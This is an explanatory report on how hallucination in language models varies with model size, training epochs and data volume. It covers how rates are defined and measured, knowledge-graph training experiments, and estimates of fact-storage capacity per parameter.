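# How Hallucination in Language Models Changes with Training Scale, and How Far It Can Be Detected

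## Deciding what to count as a hallucination and what to vary as scale

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The result usually reads well, but some of it is false. Researchers call a model's fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or unsupported. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

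A study must define what counts as a hallucination and what "larger" means before it can test whether larger training runs make hallucinations rarer and whether some further procedure can catch the ones that remain.

### How a model learns and how it answers

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. DEEPSEEK, for instance, becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds the name contains.

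The model is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The average of these penalties is the loss. Pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false. In post-training, developers then adjust the model to follow instructions and to avoid some of the falsehoods it has picked up.

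An epoch is one full pass over the training data. An exposure is one occurrence of a given fact during training, in any wording. In ordinary text, the number of exposures per epoch varies by fact. A single epoch may contain Einstein's birthday many times and a stranger's only once, in an obituary.

To produce an answer, the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At temperature 1, the model draws them in those proportions. At 0.5, the proportions become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. So at temperature 1, the same model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next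 time.

### What can grow in a training run

Training scale covers the number of parameters, the amount of data, the number of passes over the data, and the computation these require. For a typical model, the computation C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can therefore train a larger model only by processing fewer tokens.

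Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out the best trade by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitting the final loss L to a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is not wholly predictable. The term with N is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the term with D is the loss added by training on too little text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimizing the loss over N gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The exponents are nearly equal. When they are equal, the condition reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), a fixed number of tokens per parameter at any compute budget. That number is about 20 by the 2022 estimate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this corresponds to a B about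 2.85 times A when α is about 0.35.

The compute-optimal size is the model size with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about the same computing budget. Many developers now deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

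The rule has two weaknesses for studying hallucination. First, the loss is an average over all tokens, and the date in an obituary contributes very little to it, so a model can be compute-optimal without having memorised the date. Second, the rule assumes that the training text is not repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues never exhausted their data, and their formula does not cover repeated epochs over the same facts.

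Researchers must also choose what to scale. They can make a training run larger by training a bigger model on the same text, training for more epochs on that text, or adding more text. The added text may reword facts already in the data, which gives the model more exposures to them, or it may contain new facts, which gives the model more to memorise. There is no reason to expect these changes to move a hallucination rate in the same direction.

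### Five errors with different causes

Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, count only output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination) or with the text it was given (intrinsic hallucination). In their example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 named Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris had hosted the 2024 Games. They consider this answer out of date rather than hallucinated, but a broader definition counts any false statement as a hallucination. Benchmarks differ in the same way, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing their results "partly compares definitions rather than methods". Sorting errors by their cause is more useful, because the cause also determines whether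 more training could help.

A model can fail to recall a fact that was in its training data. For example, it may train on a page that lists an album's tracks and still name a song that isn't on the album. The model can't work out a track listing from a rule, so it has to memorise it, which takes parameters and repeated exposure. Larger models and more epochs should therefore reduce this error more directly than any other.

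Repeating the training data cannot teach a model a fact that the data doesn't contain. If no document mentions a cat's birthday, any date the model gives is a guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, contrasts such facts with spelling, which follows consistent patterns, so spelling errors disappear with scale. The paper derives a lower bound on hallucination for such facts from an estimator due to Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample that occurs exactly once estimates the chance that the next item drawn will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, which is the goal of pretraining, and it would not apply to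 a model that declined every doubtful question. More text helps here only if it contains the missing fact. To be certain that a model had never seen a fact, Bang and colleagues asked about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and counted any description as a hallucination.

Sometimes a model states a falsehood because its training data contains it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. They found the conflict while checking questions for SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. A model that has learned the wrong date will repeat it, faithfully reproducing its training text. Further epochs would, if anything, entrench the error. Better data would help, and so may post-training, which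 Kalai and colleagues credit with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

A model can also contradict a source that the user has supplied. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reports that the regulator approved it in 2019. The model has misread the source, and knowledge memorized in training does not fix that. Such knowledge may even cause the error. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a model that is given the text "Google was founded in 2001" and answers 1998, which is true but contradicts the document. More training may improve a model's reading while also strengthening the memorized knowledge that competes with the source, so the net effect is hard to predict.

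Last, a model may give a wrong answer even though it can state the right one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, added an instruction to be factual and precise and a sample question and answer, it named the Arctic fox. They put each question to three small models six times, once at temperature zero and five times at 0.5, and kept the questions that a model got right every time. Under altered prompts the models then missed 4% to 24% of them, most often when the prompt itself contained wrong answers. A further instruction to be accurate corrected between 9% and 51% of these errors, depending on the model and prompt. The same instruction corrected at most about 3% of errors on questions that a model had never answered correctly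 in six tries. The study excluded questions that a model got right only some of the time, which are common in practice.

Scale seems to affect memorising and retrieving unevenly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it when given the original passage up to the answer, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the four questions asked for the fact in reverse, since a model may be able to name the club where the band Oasis first played but not the band that first played at that club. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that were neither stored nor known from 85% to 23%, and a growing share of the remaining errors concerned facts that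 the model had stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much larger, stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet such models failed to retrieve 26% to 34% when they had to answer at once and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Some of this gap comes from the test itself, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but doesn't count as known if the model fails any one of four questions. The test explains the trend within the Gemma family less easily, since the same criteria applied to every size.

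Outsiders can seldom tell these errors apart in a commercial model, because its training data is secret or too large to search. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on only a database of facts, so they could look up whether the training data contained the right answer.

### The share of what?

Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Precision is the share of a model's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the available correct answers that the model produces. Hron and colleagues note that "an easy way to hallucinate less is to make fewer claims." For example, if a model is asked for the tracks of a twelve-song album and names only three, all of them real, its precision is 100% but its recall is 25%.

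Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, each with one right answer. It answers 60 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines to answer 10. Its recall is 60%, and its precision is 60 out of 90, or 67%. Its hallucination rate is 30% if the denominator is all 100 questions, but 75% if the denominator is only the 40 it did not answer correctly.

Both figures are in use. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as errors divided by all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by the sum of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis kept that formula in the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The share of all questions reflects how often a user will get a false answer. The other figure reflects what the model does when it lacks the answer, and it can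 stay the same while the model improves. Suppose a larger model gets 80 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines 5. Its rate among all questions has halved to 15%, but its rate among questions not answered correctly is still 75%, because it has learned more facts and guesses just as often about the rest.

Bang and colleagues use a third denominator, the number of questions the model attempted, which makes the hallucination rate equal to one minus precision. The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two models. The table applies all three denominators to the example of 60, 30 and 10, and to the SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues reported for two 2024 models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

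| Wrong answers as a share of | Worked example | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30% | 20% | 61% |
| questions not answered correctly | 75% | 21% | 98% |
| questions attempted | 33% | 79% | 61% |

Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 75% of the questions, and GPT-4o declined 1%. Haiku hallucinated far less than GPT-4o by the first two measures but more by the last. None of the three measures shows that Haiku answered only 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o.

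### What to fix before quoting a rate

Researchers must first decide which kind of error to measure, because that determines which questions belong in the test. Questions about facts known to be in the training data test memory, questions about invented bookstores test whether a model guesses, and summaries test reading. If a test mixes these, its hallucination rate depends on the mixture. Researchers must then choose the denominator and decide how to grade answers that are hedged or partly correct. Wei and colleagues mark a wrong name as incorrect even if the model adds that it is not sure, while Calderon and colleagues leave partly correct answers out of the count.

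Researchers should report the sampling temperature and whether the model was allowed to decline, because both affect the hallucination rate without any change to the model. Jackson and colleagues tell the model that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Many other tests give no credit for abstaining, so guessing can only help the score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question: a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A mistake loses one point when t is 0.5 and nine points when t is 0.9.

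A result from Hron and colleagues is an example of a rate with all four choices stated. On facts that their largest and longest-trained model had seen in training, about 5% of all its answers were wrong at temperature 1, with no option to decline, and about 1.5% were wrong at temperature zero.

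## Measuring recall of facts known to be in the training data

In a 2024 experiment, Hron and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models only on a database of facts, prompted the models for those facts and checked every answer against the database. They chose this setup so that only a failure to memorise could explain an error on a fact from the training data.

### A training set with known contents

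The facts came from Google's knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (album, has track, song title). A program can list every object that the graph holds for a given subject and predicate, and so check whether a model's answer was in its training data. The graph is also consistent with itself, so a model never trains on conflicting facts. Because the graph mirrors the structure of real-world information, Hron and colleagues hoped that their models would make errors similar to those of models trained on ordinary text.

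They wrote each triple as a string, with a different special token before the subject, predicate and object. With these markers, the model doesn't have to learn grammar or match different phrasings, so it has little left to learn except the facts. But the format also makes the task harder, because the model sees each fact exactly once per epoch, and learning one triple helps little with another unless they share an item.

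The team then divided the subjects at random into three groups, and every triple went with its subject.

| Set | Language model trains on it | Detector trains on it | Triples in the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | yes | yes, on samples of 1% and 10% | 556 million |
| Partially visible | yes | no | 1.6 million |
| Invisible | no | no | 19,311 |

The study includes the partially visible set to test its detectors on facts that the language model has seen but the detectors have not.

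Splitting the triples by subject avoids two problems. A random split could put half of an album's tracks in the training set and leave out the rest. If a model then correctly deduced one of the missing tracks, the lookup would label a right answer a hallucination. A model can also infer one fact about a subject from another. If it has seen a person's date of birth, it can work out the person's age, so a question about the age would not test an unseen fact.

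The team also dropped every subject-predicate pair with more than 20 objects. Several pairs had hundreds, which would have been hard to analyse.

### Training and testing the models

Hron and colleagues trained models with 3.15 million, 25.2 million, 113 million, 403 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters, which represent the tokens in the vocabulary. They trained for up to 200 epochs on a random 1% sample of the graph, up to 20 on a random 10% sample and up to 2 on the full graph. Each limit comes to 520,000 training steps, so the longest runs at a given model size used the same amount of compute. The hallucination rates they report are for the 1% and 10% samples.

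Each training length was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each step changes the parameters and shrinks that amount towards the end. Saving copies of the model partway through one long run would have taken less compute, but it would have made short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one trained for the same number of steps on a schedule of that length.

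To test a model, the team gave it a subject and a predicate and had it complete the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if the graph did not list that object for that pair, and calculated the hallucination rate as a share of all answers. The training data contained no examples of declining to answer, so whenever a model failed to recall a fact, it produced a false statement.

This test checks answers against the graph, so a true answer that the graph lacks counts as a hallucination, and an answer that repeats an error in the graph counts as correct. This is the right standard for seen facts because the experiment measures whether a model can reproduce its training data.

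### More passes lower the rate, and more facts raise it

On a fixed set of facts, models hallucinated less when they were larger or trained for longer. A model of a given size needed at least 20 epochs to come close to its lowest rate, whereas the usual practice was to train for one epoch or a few. Even after 100 epochs on the 1% sample, every model still got more than 5% of seen facts wrong at temperature 1. The largest model reached about 5% with the longest training. Contrary to this trend, the hallucination rates of the 113-million and 403-million-parameter models rose slightly at some point on the 1% sample, although their training loss did not. Hron and colleagues rule out a failed training run but do not otherwise explain the rises.

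A later experiment suggests why models learn so little from one or two passes. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, by default with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the test biographies used wordings that the model had not seen for that person. The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then plateaued for a long stretch, at the best level possible without information about any individual, before they began to connect names with attributes.

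The number of training steps in the plateau, before learning began, grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so the number of exposures per person stayed about the same. Zucchet and colleagues traced the delay to the model's attention patterns, which control what information passes from one token to another. During the plateau, these patterns develop to link a name to the place where its attribute must appear. When the team restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. If models trained on triples go through a similar stage, those that see each triple only once or twice may finish training before they start to memorise individual facts.

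At the same model size and number of epochs, models trained on the 10% sample hallucinated more often on seen facts than models trained on the 1% sample, even though their training used ten times the computation. Both samples are random, so their facts are equally hard on average. A model is more likely to miss a given fact when it has ten times as many to learn.

A model with a higher hallucination rate can still recall as many facts in total. A model that recalls 95% of 6.5 million triples recalls about 6.2 million facts. A model trained on 65 million triples would match that total by recalling fewer than 10% of them.

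Training on too many facts can nevertheless reduce the number a model recalls. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found that accuracy falls below what a model's capacity allows whenever the training facts contain more information than the model can hold. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear far more often than others. They used the training loss to choose which facts to leave out and to even out how often the rest appeared. With this selection, a 110-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the data. Training for more epochs does not make up for insufficient capacity. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), models with too many triples to learn could not recall 95% of them within 3,000 epochs.

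### Why a full memory produces false answers

The models in the 2024 experiment had no way to decline, so they had to output an answer even when they failed to recall the fact. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that even when a model can express doubt, being unsure about the facts it has no room to store is not the most efficient use of limited memory.

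The theorem concerns a large set of plausible statements, only a few of which are true. The true ones follow no pattern, and the model has seen all of them in training. It gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. The theorem states that the least memory the model needs per true fact equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between its scores on true statements and its scores on false ones.

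If the model accepts every true statement and a share ε of the false ones, the divergence is log₂(1/ε) bits. Accepting 1% of the false statements takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of ε takes one more bit for every fact in memory. The memory required grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Removing the last few errors therefore takes a lot of memory, and training on an average loss creates little pressure to remove them.

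Guo and Li also work out how an ideal model with a fixed amount of memory behaves under a logarithmic penalty, the kind used in pretraining. It gives high confidence to all the facts, and gives each false statement either zero confidence or the same confidence as a fact. The best strategy is therefore to hallucinate on some falsehoods with full confidence rather than to forget facts or hedge. Small models trained on random strings showed this tendency, as did larger pretrained models after further training on real book numbers (ISBNs).

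The proof assumes that facts have no pattern. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added patterns to test whether rules compete with facts for memory. They trained models on symbolic triples, some of which followed from others by a rule, such as the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. They then set a confidence threshold just low enough to accept every true triple and counted the false ones that also passed. With the number of training facts held constant, more false triples passed as the number of rules increased from 16 to 6,400, and fewer passed when the models were larger.

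These figures count the false statements that pass the model's threshold, so they are not comparable with a share of generated answers. The threshold also depends on the single fact that the model has learned least well, so one badly learned triple could let many false ones through. Even so, the effect of size is in the same direction as in Hron and colleagues' results.

### Facts that the models never saw

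Every model in the 2024 experiment hallucinated on at least 50% of the unseen facts. Many of those facts were track listings and dates of birth, which nobody could deduce from the rest of the graph. The correct answers presumably came from predicates with only a few likely objects, where a guess has a fair chance of being right. Hron and colleagues found that neither model size nor training length changed the hallucination rate on unseen facts much, but it could start to rise past about 20 epochs, more clearly at temperature zero. Training long enough to memorise the seen facts therefore reduced the models' ability to infer unseen ones.

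Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with biographies show one way this could happen. As soon as their models learned facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people who were not in the training data. Before that, the models could only predict employers and birthplaces based on how common each was, which is the best possible prediction for a person not in the data.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, help separate the effects of model size and long training. They trained models from scratch on about 310,000 triples from Freebase, another knowledge graph that Google released. They then tested the models on triples left out of training, with ten options for the right object. Loss on the training triples fell steadily as models grew. After long training, loss on the unseen triples fell with size and then rose.

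A larger model could still match the best result if training stopped at the right moment, so the damage came from training it for too long. Stopping early is little help to a developer who also wants the model to recall the facts it saw, because that recall was still improving between 100 and 200 epochs in the experiment by Hron and colleagues.

### Lower temperature gives fewer false answers and fewer true ones

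On facts seen in training, the best model hallucinates about 5% of the time at temperature 1 and 1.5% of the time at temperature zero. Even if the model always failed at temperature 1 on the prompts it gets wrong at temperature zero, those prompts would account for only 1.5 of the 5 percentage points. It follows, although the paper does not say so, that at least 70% of the errors at temperature 1 occur on prompts the model answers correctly at temperature zero. In those cases the model has stored a right answer, but random sampling produces a wrong one.

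At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer every time, so it misses facts when a subject-predicate pair has several correct objects. To measure this effect, Hron and colleagues drew 16 answers for every pair at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Recall here was the share of a pair's objects that appeared at least once among the 16 answers, averaged over all pairs. Raising the temperature increased recall but lowered precision.

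At temperature zero, a model asked 16 times for a track on a 12-track album gives the same title each time. If the title is right, precision is 100% and recall is 1/12, or 8%. At temperature 1, a perfect model that gives each track a probability of 1/12 would miss a given track in all 16 draws with probability (11/12)¹⁶, or about 25%, so its expected recall is 75%. With 20 objects, the most the team allowed, expected recall is 56%. Even a model with perfect memory would therefore score below 100% on this measure, and the shortfall grows with the number of objects.

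A real model sampled at temperature 1 also gives some false titles. If 5% of its answers are false, 16 samples will contain 0.8 false titles on average. A user who keeps sampling to complete the track listing will probably collect a song that isn't on the album.

### Does a 5% rate need a model ten times the optimal size?

Hron and colleagues conclude that to hallucinate on 5% or less of its training data, a model must be an order of magnitude larger than the compute-optimal size, which requires correspondingly more computation. They don't show the calculation. The estimate below is this report's own, based on their figures and Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

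The model's 256-token window holds about 20 triples, or about 13 tokens per triple. The 1% sample has about 6.5 million triples, so one epoch is roughly 83 million tokens. The rule was made for text that the model sees once, so the answer depends on how many of the repeated passes one counts.

| Epochs counted | Training tokens | Compute-optimal size at 20 tokens per parameter | 1.61 billion as a multiple of it |
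|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 million | 4 million | about 390 |
| 20 | 1.7 billion | 83 million | 19 |
| 100 | 8.3 billion | 415 million | 3.9 |
| 200 | 16.6 billion | 830 million | 1.9 |

The model was ten times the optimal size only if one counts about 40 epochs of training. "An order of magnitude" is a fair description at 20 epochs, where the hallucination rate comes close to its minimum for a given model size. But the model reached a 5% rate in its longest run, of 200 epochs, and if all of those count, it was only about twice the optimal size.

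The computation used in training gives another way to judge the model's size. By the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, training 1.61 billion parameters on 16.6 billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, D equals 20N and C equals 120N², so the best size for that budget is √(C/120), or about 1.16 billion parameters. The actual model was 1.4 times as large.

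It is unclear whether 200 passes should count in full. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) tested repetition on ordinary web text with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. When repeated tokens were counted, the best allocation stayed at 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, which supports applying the rule to repeated text, but only for limited repetition. With 500 million distinct tokens, predicted loss on unseen text was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and any further computation increased it.

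Their measure of the cost of repetition shows how far the 2024 experiment went beyond that range. The extra loss, compared with training on fresh text, grows almost in proportion to

z = (R − 1)N/U

where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The largest value of z in their main experiment was about 100. For the 1.61-billion-parameter model after 200 epochs, z is about 3,900.

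In an earlier study, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that repetition stays useful for longer. They trained 93 models on 100 million distinct tokens of web text, nearly the size of the 1% sample. The compute-optimal model for a single epoch would have about 7 million parameters. Loss on unseen text was lowest with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, or roughly 140 million to 420 million parameters. The model that reached 5% has 1.61 billion parameters, 4 to 11 times as many. The two studies differ widely on how many epochs are useful, but in both, the best model for predicting new text is much smaller than that one.

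The word "requires" is also poorly supported, because the team tested only five model sizes. If all 200 epochs are counted, the compute-optimal size is 830 million parameters. The team tested no model between 403 million parameters, which did not reach 5%, and 1.61 billion, which did, so the experiment can't show whether an 830-million model would have reached 5% too. The 403-million model was also one of the two with unexplained upticks, and the team did not search for the best learning rate at every size.

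The factor of ten depends on how repeated tokens are counted, which the rule does not specify. It is safer to conclude that low error on seen facts took a larger model than the rule recommends, by every count above, and far more epochs than developers normally use. The rule is also meant to minimise loss on text, and about 3 of the 13 tokens in each triple are markers that a model soon predicts perfectly. There is no particular reason to expect 20 tokens per parameter to be the best ratio for memorising triples.

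### Why adding data raises this rate but lowers ordinary loss

Hron and colleagues contrast the harm from extra data with established scaling laws, under which more training data lowers the loss. The two findings are compatible because scaling laws describe how well a model predicts unseen text, while the hallucination rate on seen facts measures how often a model gets facts from its training data wrong.

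Training loss measures different things with and without repeated text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to training loss without repeated text, so every token was new when the model predicted it, and the loss was a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. In the 200th epoch, the model has already seen every token 199 times. Its training loss then mostly reflects memory, so it is unsurprising that the loss rises when there is more to remember.

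Adding training data can improve a model's predictions of new text while worsening its recall of facts in the training set. Suppose a developer adds a million obituaries. The model gets better at predicting the text of a new obituary, because it has learned how obituaries are usually written and at what ages people tend to die. But it also has a million more dates to memorise, which compete with the earlier dates for the model's limited capacity.

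Loss on unseen text reveals little about how often a model was exposed to each passage in training. Muennighoff and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one for four epochs on 44 billion distinct tokens and the other for one epoch on 178 billion. Loss on unseen text was only 0.5% higher for the model with repeated data, although it had four times as many exposures to each passage and a quarter as much distinct text to remember. In experiments on triples, Hron and colleagues found that such differences in exposure and in the number of facts had a large effect on recall.

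They suggest another reason extra data helps in ordinary training: new text often restates facts the model has already read. If so, more text could improve both the loss and recall of common facts. They could not test this with their own data, because no triple in it occurs twice.

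## Estimating how large a model must be to store a set of facts

The 2024 knowledge-graph experiment covered only five model sizes, too few for a developer to work out what size of model another set of facts would need. A rough estimate requires knowing how much information the facts contain and how much a model can hold per parameter.

### Counting the information in a fact

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one value out of K equally likely ones takes log₂ K bits, so a fact with more possible values takes more bits to store.

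*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses invented people so that the number of bits needed to store the facts about each person can be calculated exactly. Each person has a birth date (67,200 possibilities, or 16.0 bits), a birth city (200, or 7.6 bits), a university (300, or 8.2 bits), a major (100, or 6.6 bits), an employer (263, or 8.0 bits) and one of two pronouns (1 bit). The unrounded values add up to 47.6 bits. The city where the person works adds nothing, because the employer determines it.

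The model must also store which people exist. If the data contain N of the 160 million possible names, each name takes about log₂(160 million/N) bits, which is 7.3 bits for a million people. This is fewer than the 27 bits needed to write out a single name, because the model doesn't have to store the names in any order. Names and facts together therefore take about 55 million bits for a million people.

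Models often learn a fact only partly, so Allen-Zhu and Li give partial credit. They add up the model's loss on the tokens of a name or value, ignoring the rest of the sentence, convert the sum to bits, and subtract it from the number of bits needed to store the whole fact. A model that gives the right birth date a probability of 1/4 still lacks 2 bits, so it is credited with 14 of the date's 16 bits.

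### Two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models based on GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters. The data described between 10,000 and 10 million people, and the models saw each fact 1,000 times. Peak storage was at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. When the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned the facts almost perfectly. A model therefore needs about B/1.8 parameters to store B bits of facts, or about 30 million parameters for the million invented people.

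With only 100 exposures, peak storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so the same facts need a model up to twice as large. The exposures can be different wordings of the same facts. Models trained on 1,000 rewordings of a biography stored slightly more than models trained on one version 1,000 times. The models trained on one version wasted some memory on its sentence structure.

After 1,000 exposures, the later Llama and Mistral architectures stored about as much as GPT-2, but after 100, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as they did. Rounding each trained parameter from 16 bits to 8 did not noticeably reduce storage, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

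Other training text can matter far more. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when the model saw each fact 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 when it saw each fact 1,000 times. Putting a special token before the useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. The 2-bit figure is therefore optimistic for a model that has to learn other things. Guo and Li also expect an ordinary model to have much less memory for random facts than its parameter count suggests, because learning language and reasoning lowers the training loss more than memorizing those facts does.

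If a model is too small, some errors on seen facts are unavoidable. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate the minimum for facts with K equally likely answers. With r bits of memory per fact, the lowest possible error rate D satisfies

log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) = r

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). For ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact. With only 2 bits, a model must get at least 19% of the seen facts wrong. An error rate of 5% takes 2.88 bits, only 13% less than perfect recall, so tolerating a few errors doesn't allow a much smaller model. The formula assumes that the model knows for free which questions its training covered. Storing that as well takes extra memory, like the names of the invented people.

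### Why other studies report different figures

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. They measured how much the trained model could compress the strings, and took the highest total across datasets of different sizes as the model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li, in contrast, measured how well a model links a name to its attributes within English sentences.

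A model can store many bits about a dataset without being able to recite any of it. Once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, the total number of bits stored levelled off. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings. If the same capacity were spread evenly over ten times as many strings, the model would store about 1 bit per token and give the correct next token a probability of only about 1 in 1,000. For a model that has to answer questions, 2 bits per parameter is the safer estimate.

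The number of bits stored per parameter also varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and a different family of models, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Storage still grew roughly in proportion to model size.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, challenge even that proportionality. They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could recall every triple in a random set, allowing up to 40,000 exposures. The model's width (how many numbers represent each token) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of triples. In their largest test, 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table were enough for 49,920 triples, or about 11 triples per parameter. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found the same logarithmic growth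 in width when training could adjust the embeddings.

However, every entity in that test had its own token, so the embedding table grew with the number of facts and held 99% of the parameters. With the table included, Basareh and colleagues measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on every set of 1,560 triples or more. In another test, they kept the number of triples at 9,216 and made the vocabulary 48 times smaller by using fewer entities and more relations. The required width rose from 6 to 45. By their parameter formula, the embedding table shrank from 99% of the model to 26%, while storage fell only from 2.2 to 1.8 bits per parameter. The total number of parameters is therefore a better guide to how much a model can store than the number outside the embedding table.

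### Counting facts instead of bits

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues measure capacity in facts rather than bits. They define it as the largest number of fact triples of which a model can recall 95%. The model answers the other 5% wrongly, so this is the number of facts at which its hallucination rate on facts seen in training reaches 5%.

They trained models with 20 million to 500 million parameters, mainly on a table of 10 million companies. For a fixed number of epochs, capacity grew linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with at most 38 million non-embedding parameters also predicted the capacity of their largest, which had 308 million. For a fixed model size, capacity followed

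C = C* − a exp(−b × epochs)

where C* is the most the model can hold after unlimited training, and a and b are fitted constants. Each further epoch closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to C*, so later epochs add less and less. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35, the models could memorise almost nothing to the 95% standard.

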